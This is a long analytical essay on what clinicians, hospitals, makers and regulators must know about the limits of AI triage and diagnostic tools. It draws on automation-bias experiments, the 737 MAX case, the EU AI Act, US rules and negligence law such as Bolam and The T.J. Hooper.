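Doctors pass on many things they haven't checked, such as a laboratory's potassium result. But the patient doesn't take that number for the doctor's own assessment, whereas "she isn't urgent" sounds like one. Some philosophers reply to Lackey that knowing something is always enough to entitle a person to say it, and that the oncologist's fault is a professional one, because she should have looked at the results first. The patient has the same complaint on either account. And the emergency doctor may not even know that the woman can wait, because a low rating is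 weak evidence about patients like her.

Another reply is that doctors' reasoning is often just as obscure to patients as a machine's. *The Deception of Certainty* responds that a patient can at least question a physician about a recommendation and judge whether the answers are plausible, which nobody can do with an opaque output. This is a real difference, but the doctor can narrow it. He may be unable to say how the software reached its 4, but he could know how often it is wrong about people over 75 and whether it took the daughter's remark into account.

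The easiest remedy is for the doctor to say where the advice came from. If he tells the patient's daughter, "The triage software suggested that she can wait, but I haven't examined her," he claims no more than he knows, and the daughter may mention something the software missed. Before he says "she can wait" on his own authority, he should have looked at the patient, or at least know that the rating is reliable for someone like her.

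### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma criticise three general rules for handling disagreement with a tool. The first is to defer to the tool, which they think is too quick to treat a tool that performs well as an expert. The second lets humans overrule the tool "when necessary" but leaves unclear when that is. They point to a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England that seriously injured five people after a human overrode a computerised safety system. The third is to ask a second clinician whenever the first disagrees with the tool, which takes time and may produce a third opinion.

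Their alternative is to ask first what the disagreement is about. Their example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while an experienced physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. The disagreement may be about evidence, because Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and the system lacks that information. It may be about how much weight to give the earlier bleeding, even with the same evidence. Or it may be about values, such as whether it is worse to risk a larger clot or a serious bleed. Dr Parker could also take the recommendation as a reason to choose a third option, a short course of the drug.

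If the nurse in the invented case had thought the woman belonged at level 2, the right response would depend on why the nurse and the tool disagreed.

| What the nurse and the tool disagree about | How it could arise with this patient | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The tool received neither the beta-blocker nor the daughter's remark | Rate the patient again by hand, using the missing facts |
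| Weight of the evidence | The tool has her age and complaint but treats them as a minor risk | Ask how accurate the tool is for such patients |
| Values | The makers chose a threshold that accepts more missed emergencies to keep the queue short | Put the patient first for now, and ask the department to review the threshold |

The nurse can deal with missing evidence herself within a minute or two. She can't work out at the desk how much weight age should get, so she depends on someone having told her what tests found. The threshold shouldn't depend on which nurse is on duty, because it sets how the whole department trades one patient's risk against another's wait. If she is unsure which kind of disagreement it is, she can choose a middle course, as Dr Parker did. For example, she could put the woman at level 3 and check her again in 15 minutes.

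In the case as first told, however, the nurse accepted the 4, so there was no disagreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma warn that a clinician and an AI system can agree and both be wrong. They cite researchers who call this "false confirmation", because the agreement makes the clinician more confident in a mistake.

Agreement between a nurse and a tool is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that a nurse is wrong about whether a patient can wait in 15 cases out of 100, and a tool in 10. If their errors are unrelated, they will be wrong about one time in 50 when they agree. If half of the tool's errors are also the nurse's, they will be wrong about one time in 17 when they agree. A nurse and a tool that both take a heart rate of 84 at face value are making the same error, so their agreement is not reassuring. For the same reason, a high rate of agreement,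 like the one some nurses had with TriageGO, doesn't by itself show good judgment.

### Whether knowing the limits changes behaviour

Clinicians who know a tool's limits may still fail to use that knowledge because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows that the suggestion is wrong. Experiments have found this bias in both experienced and trained clinicians.

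An American study published in JAMA in December 2023 tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of sudden breathing failure. They judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in everyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians using biased models also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had supposedly influenced the advice, which could have revealed that the model was using irrelevant areas. They still did 9.1 points worse than without AI. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that such models could be systematically biased, so teaching them about this might help.

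Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The product didn't exist, so the experiment measured how the readers responded to advice labelled as AI, not how a real tool would affect a clinic.

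*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in the advice offered to half of the physicians on three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

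Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with sound advice named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with the faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the differences on the other three were about twice as large as the overall differences.

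The trial can't show whether training helps, because it had no group of untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without the advice. It does show that knowing in general that language models make mistakes isn't enough to catch a particular one, and the course could not have told the doctors which three cases to distrust.

A more specific cue seems to help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to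 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small. The trial can't show which part of the cue produced the benefit.

The colour of the light came from the average assessment of three other language models. That could be a weakness, since Srirag and colleagues found that language models agreed with one another more than with the correct triage level. If all three focused on the chief complaint, the light would be green for the weak 79-year-old. A cue based on the tool's measured record with patients over 75 would be more useful in her case.

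Without such a cue, clinicians may not notice a fault even when it shows in their own patients' results. For the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 120 doctors online and analysed the answers of 105. Each doctor decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

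The doctors generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results. Their own treatment decisions probably hid the fact that the labels were wrong. Suppose a doctor treats 20 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 10 of the other 30. On average, 16 patients in the first group and 11 in the second will recover, which seems to confirm the labels even though the drug works equally well in both groups. Doctors who considered the AI less reliable showed no detectable difference in how much the labels affected whom they treated, so a sceptical attitude alone may offer little protection. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that either.

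These doctors had only a label and an outcome to go on. A triage nurse can see and question her patient but seldom learns the outcome. The tool's rating also affects how soon anyone discovers that a patient is seriously ill.

All of these experiments used written or simulated cases, and most concerned diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised research on language-model support has used fixed texts or structured tasks rather than conversations in progress. None of the experiments tested whether nurses who have read "this tool underrates patients over 75 with vague complaints" will act on that warning during a night shift. The results so far support a specific on-screen reminder more than a general course on AI. Until someone tests this at a triage desk, a hospital that issues a warning should check whether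 nurses' ratings of older patients change.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A nurse can correct a triage tool only if she can still triage without one. In 2025, researchers reported in the Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology that doctors at four Polish centres may have lost some skill after they started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

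Critics pointed out that the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have missed more. The patients may also have been different. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. Unless the software made them worse while they were using it, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were under greater pressure. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

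The study is therefore a reason to watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't prove that any occurred. A more plausible worry is that people who learn with the tool will never acquire the skill. A nurse who learns triage with a suggestion always on the screen may never have to decide a difficult case alone. She would then be unable to check an output and bound to follow it, as Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven describe. She would also have no skill to fall back on when the software was down.

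Patients may legitimately expect triage nurses to stay able to judge, because a nurse's power to change a rating protects patients only if the nurse can tell when the rating is wrong. Hospitals can help by having nurses choose a triage level before they see the tool's, at least for some patients on each shift. This takes a few extra seconds and keeps the nurse's rating more independent of the tool's. It also gives the department a record of its nurses' unaided ratings, which it can compare over the years. If those ratings get worse, the nurses need more practice without the tool.

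### Whether patients must be told

In later work, Hatherley also argues that clinicians have no general duty to tell patients when they use AI. He thinks the usual arguments for such a duty fail, whether they appeal to risk, patients' rights, autonomy or what is relevant to a patient's decision. He adds that requiring disclosure could harm patients by making inappropriate uses of AI socially acceptable and helping those responsible avoid blame. A clinician who has told a patient about the software may seem to have done everything required, even if it was the wrong software to use.

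A hospital could realistically print "we may use AI in your care" on its admission forms and do nothing about the warning on the maker's website. As with the imagined sign admitting that staff didn't know the tool's faults, telling patients about a risk doesn't release the staff from managing it. This is an objection to treating disclosure as sufficient, but a hospital could have a duty both to disclose and to use the tool properly.

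Bjerring and Busch defend an ideal of shared decisions, which supports telling patients what a decision is based on, because they can't take part in it otherwise. This argument is strongest when the patient has a choice to make. In the blood clot case, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma think that disagreeing with the system gives Dr Parker a duty of transparency. The patient has to live with either the clot or the risk of bleeding, and may care that a well-tested system recommended the opposite of what the doctor advises. A patient at the triage desk doesn't choose her level, so the argument gives her a weaker claim to be told.

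If patients have a right to refuse AI-assisted care, as some ethicists argue, they can exercise it only if they know AI is being used. In triage, honouring a refusal would be easy, because the nurse could use the paper scale. The right wouldn't require clinicians to mention every program that affects a patient, since hospitals use so many that patients would learn nothing useful from a full list.

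Telling patients or their families about a triage tool also has a practical benefit. Suppose the nurse had said to the daughter, "The computer suggests that your mother can wait, but it only has what I've typed in. Is there anything else?" The daughter might have repeated that her mother was not herself, or added that her mother had never been confused before. Asking would take ten seconds and could bring out the evidence that the tool lacked. The nurse would still have to know that such a remark can justify a level 2.

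## Sharing the duty among clinicians, hospitals, makers and regulators

No clinician has time to study every tool that affects her patients. Suppose a hospital has 200 clinicians and eight AI tools, each updated four times a year. If studying an update properly takes three hours, a clinician who studied all 32 updates would spend 96 hours a year, and the whole staff would spend 19,200. That is roughly the working year of 11 full-time employees, and it would leave clinicians less time for patients.

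The hospital could instead have a specialist study each update and write a summary that everyone else can read in five minutes.

| How the hospital divides the work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Every clinician studies every update | 19,200 |
| One specialist studies each update, and everyone else reads every summary | About 630 |
| Two specialists study each update separately, and everyone else reads every summary | 720 |
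| One specialist studies each update, and the others read summaries only for the two tools they each use | About 230 |

A second specialist is probably worth the extra 90 hours or so. If a lone specialist overlooks a limitation, all 200 clinicians will miss it. If two specialists each overlooked one limitation in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook only one in 100. Sending people only the summaries they need also saves time and makes a nurse like Priya less likely to miss the important one among hundreds of others.

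These figures hold only if the specialist can find out what has changed. The nurse in the invented case lacked access as well as time, and however a hospital divides the work, it can't give its staff test results that the maker hasn't released. It is also wasteful for every hospital to do the same reading. If 500 hospitals use the same eight tools, their specialists will spend 48,000 hours a year on the same 32 updates. The makers could save them much of that time by explaining each update clearly once.

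### What the nurse can't hand over

The nurse still has to read the summary and recognise the patient it describes. A specialist can write "over 75 with a vague complaint", but he won't be at the desk when a 79-year-old says she feels weak. The nurse also has to report apparent failures, because she may be the only person who sees both the rating and the patient.

Reporting is the easiest of these tasks to neglect, since it helps later patients rather than the one being treated. Suppose a fault noticeably affects one case a month at each of 20 hospitals. A nurse who sees two or three of these cases a year may think each was a fluke. But the hospitals together have 240 a year, so even if staff report only one in ten, the maker will receive 24 similar complaints. If nobody reports any, the maker may assume the tool is working well.

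The nurse needn't check the specialist's work, but she should know whom to ask when a summary makes no sense. If nobody has the job, she has to say so.

### Trusting developers and review boards

Clinicians already depend on other people to assess AI. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system themselves. They had to trust its developers, as well as the review boards and internal bodies that approve systems for hospital use.

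One clinician complained that European device regulation examines matters such as privacy and reliability but has no real step for clinical validation, and wanted something like the successive trial phases that new drugs go through. If that clinician is right, approval may not show whether a device works in clinical use, which is what the people relying on that approval most want to know.

The clinicians wanted to know a tool's limits, which patients it suited and how much weight to give it against their own judgement, while the AI experts concentrated on measures of performance. One expert suspected most doctors understand roughly what a good overall score is but assume it applies to every patient. A summary written only by engineers could therefore be accurate and still leave out the warning about people over 75. The hospital's specialist needs to know enough about both software and patients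 to notice the omission.

Clinicians without formal training in a system had found their own ways to learn what it does. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vigorous patient might respond to treatment. This is a sensible experiment, but nobody has shown that the answer for a 70-year-old is right for a fit 80-year-old. In triage the habit would be dangerous, because entering a lower age could remove one of the few facts that might have led the software to rate the patient as more urgent. Hospitals that introduce a tool without training their staff should expect them to improvise like this.

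The interviews can't show how common these views are. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, all worked in specialised centres, and none was a triage nurse. Mingels and colleagues think people who volunteer for such research tend to be more interested in technology than most. If these volunteers couldn't assess the systems alone, their less interested colleagues are unlikely to be able to.

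### Liability without control

A clinician who has to trust others may still take the blame for their mistakes. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call such a clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a machine's other parts. Their white paper presents the findings of Shared CAIRE, a British project on how decision-support tools affect the clinicians who use them.

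In the study, doctors specialising in diabetes or obstetrics held mock consultations with actors, using a prototype that simulated AI. Each doctor worked through three cases with different forms of support, drawn at random from six that ranged from no AI to a chatbot that had already spoken to the patient. Afterwards, clinicians and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. When asked who would be responsible, several doctors answered "Me". Lawton and colleagues think the doctors are probably right about the present law, which makes it hard to hold AI makers to account for a defective product. The European Union has revised its rules on defective products, but the United Kingdom, now outside the Union, still has a regime based on a 1985 directive.

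The MPS Foundation, which paid for the project, belongs to the Medical Protection Society. The Society defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in sharing liability more widely, but the argument can be judged on its merits. The nurse controls whether she accepts a 4, but not the threshold that produced it, the records used to train the software or how the maker announces its faults. Whoever controls those things can correct an error for every future patient, but has less reason to look for errors if clinicians are always held liable for them. Lawton and colleagues want each party's liability to match what it controls, so that designers and the organisations that install a tool share it with clinicians.

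Until the law changes, they recommend that AI tools supply information without making recommendations. The doctors in the study generally preferred a version that showed relevant risks and left the decision to them. That approach suits a planned consultation about insulin or a caesarean better than it suits triage. The triage level is itself a recommendation, and the tool would do little without it. The screen could show "2 per cent risk of intensive care" instead of a triage level of 4, but the nurse would have to turn that into a level within a minute or so, and a low percentage can be just as falsely reassuring. The doctors' preference also doesn't show which version is better for patients.

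The white paper also recommends that companies tell clinicians what a tool is for, where they tested it, what its training data left out and where they set its thresholds, and that hospitals give staff protected time to learn this. Both steps would help at any triage desk. In the invented hospital, reading all the summaries takes each clinician two hours and 40 minutes a year. A hospital that won't set aside that time can hardly blame its nurses for not knowing what the summaries contain.

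### Whether a hospital can know something

Dividing the work creates a new danger: hospital staff may hold all the necessary knowledge between them without anyone putting it together. Suppose an inquiry into the invented case found that a purchasing officer had seen the maker's notice about older patients but didn't know which department used the product. An analyst had noticed that more patients rated 4 were going to intensive care. A senior nurse remembered two older people collapsing in the waiting room, and the technician who installed the software knew it had no field for medicines. Did the hospital know that its tool was unsafe for patients like the 79-year-old?

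One way to answer is to add up what the staff knew. An American appeals court accepted this approach in 1987, when it upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. The rule stops an organisation from escaping responsibility by keeping its staff ignorant of one another's work. It is less convincing as an account of knowledge, because nobody in the invented hospital had drawn the conclusion that the four facts supported, and the hospital made all its decisions as if the tool were sound.

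It seems better to say that a hospital knows something when the information is where it will guide the relevant decisions. In this sense, if the prescribing system will stop the next doctor from ordering penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the hospital knows about the allergy even while every doctor who treated her is asleep. By this test, the invented hospital didn't know about the fault. Nor did the hospital that filed the warning under the product's old name, where Tomas couldn't find it.

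The hospital's ignorance is no defence if it should have known. Goldberg left open how his account applies to groups, but his conditions fit this case well. Patients were entitled to expect the hospital to know whether its triage was safe, and the hospital could have found out by putting together what its staff had already noticed.

It is harder to say which person was at fault. The purchasing officer has the weakest excuse, since a safety notice matters to somebody and asking who used the product would have taken a few minutes. The analyst and the senior nurse could each have mentioned what they had seen, though neither had much reason to think it had to do with the software. Even if all four had spoken up, they would have needed someone to tell. Most of the blame belongs to whoever had the authority to appoint that person and could have foreseen the need. If this was the hospital's first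 such tool and nobody had foreseen the need for such a person, perhaps no individual deserves much blame. The hospital would still owe the patient an explanation and whatever could be done to put things right, and its managers could no longer say they hadn't foreseen it if a similar failure happened again.

A hospital can't solve the problem just by paying another company to monitor its tools. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that work can move between organisations more easily than responsibility for it can. The hospital may pay another company to study updates, but patients will still expect the hospital to answer for it when something goes wrong.

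Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation moves its decision rules into instructions for AI agents, and those instructions have no owner, version history or record of testing. A much simpler version could arise at the triage desk if the charge nurse taped up a note reading "Over 75 and vague: triage by hand". Two years later, the maker might have corrected the fault and the charge nurse might have left, but staff would be afraid to take the note down because nobody knew why it was there. If the note included a name, a date and the software version, the next charge nurse could decide whether the rule was still needed.

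### Testing a tool where it will be used

Hospitals have to discover some limitations for themselves, because a maker can't test its tool on every hospital's patients. Zahran and colleagues point out that when American regulators clear a stroke program, they authorise a particular use, which doesn't establish that the program is superior in every hospital or for every group of patients. To show how accuracy can fall in a new setting, they give the example of a program trained to recognise Parkinson's disease from speech. Its area under the curve was 0.889 on people set aside at random from the original data, but 0.821 and 0.784 on two sets of people from clinics that weren't in its training data.

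Many American hospitals don't make this check. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 65 per cent of the hospitals in a 2023 survey used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44 per cent for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to test. The hospitals' own answers don't show how thorough the tests were. Still, they suggest that patients at poorer hospitals are more exposed to faults nobody has looked for.

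Even a conscientious hospital may have too few patients to detect a fault in a particular group. In the example of 2,000 arrivals, the tool caught 31 of 40 older emergencies, so its true sensitivity for older patients could be anywhere from about 62 to 88 per cent. If ten such departments pooled their results and found the same rate, 310 out of 400, the range would narrow to about 73 to 81 per cent. They could then be confident that the tool did worse for older patients than its overall figure of 90 per cent. Hospitals can't easily organise this among themselves, but the maker has all of them as customers and a regulator can require them to report. Each hospital should still check its own results, because the tool may work badly there even if the pooled figure is good.

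### What the 737 MAX pilots weren't told

Pilots are expected to know their aircraft thoroughly, and airlines and regulators test them on it. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated flight-control system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The system relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia after MCAS repeatedly forced its nose down. All 189 people on board died. Most 737 MAX pilots first heard of MCAS in the weeks after that crash.

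Those pilots were ignorant much as Owen was when his hospital left him off the mailing list. They couldn't have looked the system up, and they had no reason to suspect it existed. The regulator also lacked complete information. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its technical pilots had misled the American officials who decided what pilots were taught. When a duty to know depends on disclosure, a maker that withholds the information becomes responsible for the resulting ignorance, and it can leave regulators as uninformed as users.

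Boeing's argument for not telling pilots about MCAS resembles the case for not teaching nurses the mathematics of their tools. Pilots already trained for a fault in which the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, shifts by itself. The response was the same whatever the cause, so Boeing reasoned that pilots didn't need to know about this one. But MCAS repeatedly stopped and restarted while other false warnings distracted the crew, so it didn't look like the fault they had practised. Users can do without an explanation of how a system works only if they know enough to recognise when it is failing.

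The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. Their written report mentioned some of the warnings but not that they had cut the power, and the next crew took off without knowing. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a nurse who corrects a bad rating and tells nobody keeps her own patient safe, but the next nurse learns nothing from it.

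Telling pilots about the system wasn't enough to make it safe. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people, even though pilots had received instructions for dealing with the fault. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor as instructed, but at that speed they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, and the system pushed the nose down again. Boeing eventually changed the software so that it compares two sensors and doesn't act repeatedly. A maker that knows of a dangerous fault therefore has to correct it where it can, and a warning to users is at best a temporary measure.

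In one respect, the nurse depends on disclosure even more than the pilots did. The pilots could feel the aircraft diving and knew at once that something was wrong. When a triage tool underrates a patient's urgency, the nurse has no such warning, because the score looks ordinary and the patient is sitting quietly.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to those who make AI systems and those who use them at work. It defines a "provider" as one who develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. A "deployer" uses a system under their own authority (definitions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). For a triage tool, the provider will normally be the maker, and the deployer will be the hospital, not the nurse it employs.

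The Act names emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, which carry the strictest requirements short of a ban. The maker's instructions for use must cover the tool's accuracy, the known circumstances that affect it and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The maker must also design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias and disregard its output. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the tool performs. It must also report serious incidents, which include malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health. The word "indirectly" matters in triage because a wrong rating harms patients by making them wait.

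These rules would require a maker to tell the hospital about a known weakness with patients over 75, but not to tell the nurse, because the Act defines instructions for use as information for the deployer. Whether she learned of the weakness would depend on how seriously the hospital took its duty to train her.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Some triage software will belong to both groups, so hospitals would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The main reason for the delay was that the technical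 standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the bodies drafting them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

The Omnibus also confirms that many older tools can stay outside the rules. If a maker lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a significant design change brings the system under the Act, and that systems meant for public authorities follow a separate rule. This exemption spares makers from redoing their paperwork for products already in use, but it could discourage improvement. A maker that rebuilt its triage model to correct the fault with older patients might have to comply in full, while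 a competitor that left a similar fault alone would not.

Since February 2025, providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way. They originally had to ensure that staff had it, but the Omnibus now requires them only to "take measures to support" it, without having to guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to its preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) takes this to mean that organisations should document their training but need not certify each person's competence.

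That is a reasonable standard for a shop with a chatbot, but too weak for a triage desk, where the charge nurse has to be sure what the person on duty knows. The Omnibus keeps the stricter duty on hospitals to give oversight to competent, trained people, but they won't have to meet it until the high-risk rules take effect. Until then, a European hospital might well satisfy the Act with one general session on AI that doesn't cover patients over 75.

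Under the Omnibus, the European Commission may limit some of the AI Act's requirements where another product law gives at least equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It may limit the articles on instructions for use and human oversight, among others, but not the article on deployers' duties. For triage software sold as a medical device, the maker's obligations may therefore end up mostly in medical device law, while the hospital's remain in the AI Act.

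### What American law requires

In the United States, a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services bars healthcare organisations that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital, from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper triage scales as well as AI. The organisations had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find.

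A triage tool that uses the patient's age would be on that list, and a hospital that then examined its effects on older people might discover the fault in the invented tool. Checking inputs is only a starting point, because age is useful in triage, and a tool that ignored it could serve older patients worse while attracting less attention. To find out who is at risk, the hospital has to compare results for different groups. How much effort is reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources and on what the maker has told it, so the duty is lighter where the maker has disclosed little.

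From January 2025, another federal rule required companies that sold certified health-record software to let users see basic facts about the predictive tools they supplied with it, such as what data a tool was trained on, how its developers had tested it and which uses they advised against. The rule didn't cover every tool that a hospital might buy separately from another company. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

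A hospital can ask for such information in the contract even if the rules don't require it. Before buying a triage tool, it could require the maker to supply accuracy figures for each age group and to send any safety warning to a named person within a fixed number of days, so that a warning could no longer go unread on a customer website for two months. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to insist on this alone, but it could negotiate jointly with other hospitals that use the same tool.

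## What courts and professional codes require of doctors and lawyers

Rules for hospitals and software makers do little for a patient who has already been harmed. In England or the United States, the patient would usually sue for negligence, and the court would have to decide what the clinicians should have known about the software. Under professional codes, the same question arises before anyone is hurt. Lawyers are a useful comparison because their codes mention technology directly and judges have begun to punish lawyers who rely on a chatbot's answers without checking them.

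### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and harm. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent person. The breach must have caused harm of a kind that the law compensates. The claimant must show that each part is more likely than not.

In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, an English case from the 1980s, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the attached monitor gave a misleadingly low reading of the oxygen in the baby's blood. Staff gave him more oxygen, and he became almost blind. The Court of Appeal held that an inexperienced doctor must meet the standard of the post he fills. The junior had done enough by asking a senior colleague to check his work, but the colleague was negligent in missing the mistake.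 In 1988 the House of Lords ordered a new trial because premature babies can lose their sight for several reasons, and nobody had proved that the oxygen was responsible.

By this standard, a court would make no allowance for a ward nurse whose managers had sent her to the triage desk at short notice, although she would be less morally to blame than a nurse who had ignored her training. She could protect herself and her patient by asking someone who knew the tool for help.

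### Whose opinion sets the standard

Judges don't know how a good triage nurse works, so they rely on evidence from other members of the profession. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A psychiatric patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors hadn't given him a relaxant drug or held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether either precaution was wise, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

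In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that expert opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical basis. A doctor had failed to come when a nurse called her to a two-year-old with breathing trouble, and the boy suffered brain damage and later died. Only a tube in his windpipe would have saved him, and the doctor said she wouldn't have inserted one even if she had come. The Lords found the expert opinion supporting that choice defensible, so the claim failed. A claimant succeeded two years later in *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority*. A family doctor had left a man with a head injury at home instead of sending him back to hospital for tests. An expert supported the doctor, but the courts held that even a small risk of such serious harm made the decision unreasonable.

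Suppose expert witnesses in the invented case testify that most triage nurses would have accepted the 4. That is a strong defence under the *Bolam* test, but *Bolitho* allows the court to ask how those nurses would have weighed the beta-blocker and the daughter's remark. "The computer is usually right" would be a poor answer, because the computer received neither piece of information. Simion objected to Goldberg that bad customs lower what others may expect. English law partly meets this objection, because a judge can reject a custom that makes no sense, though custom still counts for a great deal.

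### The tugs without radios

A more famous American case concerns poor custom. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter. The *Hooper* and *Montrose* had no working radio receivers, and most tug owners didn't supply receivers.

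In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with radio receivers, even though receivers were not yet standard in the industry. A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required."

*The T.J. Hooper* is a better guide to how hospitals should handle the warning on the maker's website than to whether they should buy a triage tool. The tugs' crews missed weather reports that others had received, and the court blamed the owners for failing to equip them to receive those reports. A hospital that gives nobody the job of reading safety notices is in the owners' position, even if other hospitals don't assign it either. The case for buying a radio receiver was much simpler than the case for buying a triage tool, because receivers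 weren't known to understate the danger to particular kinds of ship.

American courts have usually deferred more to doctors than Hand did to tug owners. An exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which eye doctors hadn't tested a woman for glaucoma because the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Washington's Supreme Court held them negligent because the test was cheap and harmless, but few other courts have followed the decision.

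### How the standard moves

The standard of care changes as evidence and practice change. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* that a clinician could be negligent for adopting a tool before anyone has properly tested it. They add that she could face criticism for refusing without good reason to use the tool once it is well tested, widely accepted and part of official guidelines.

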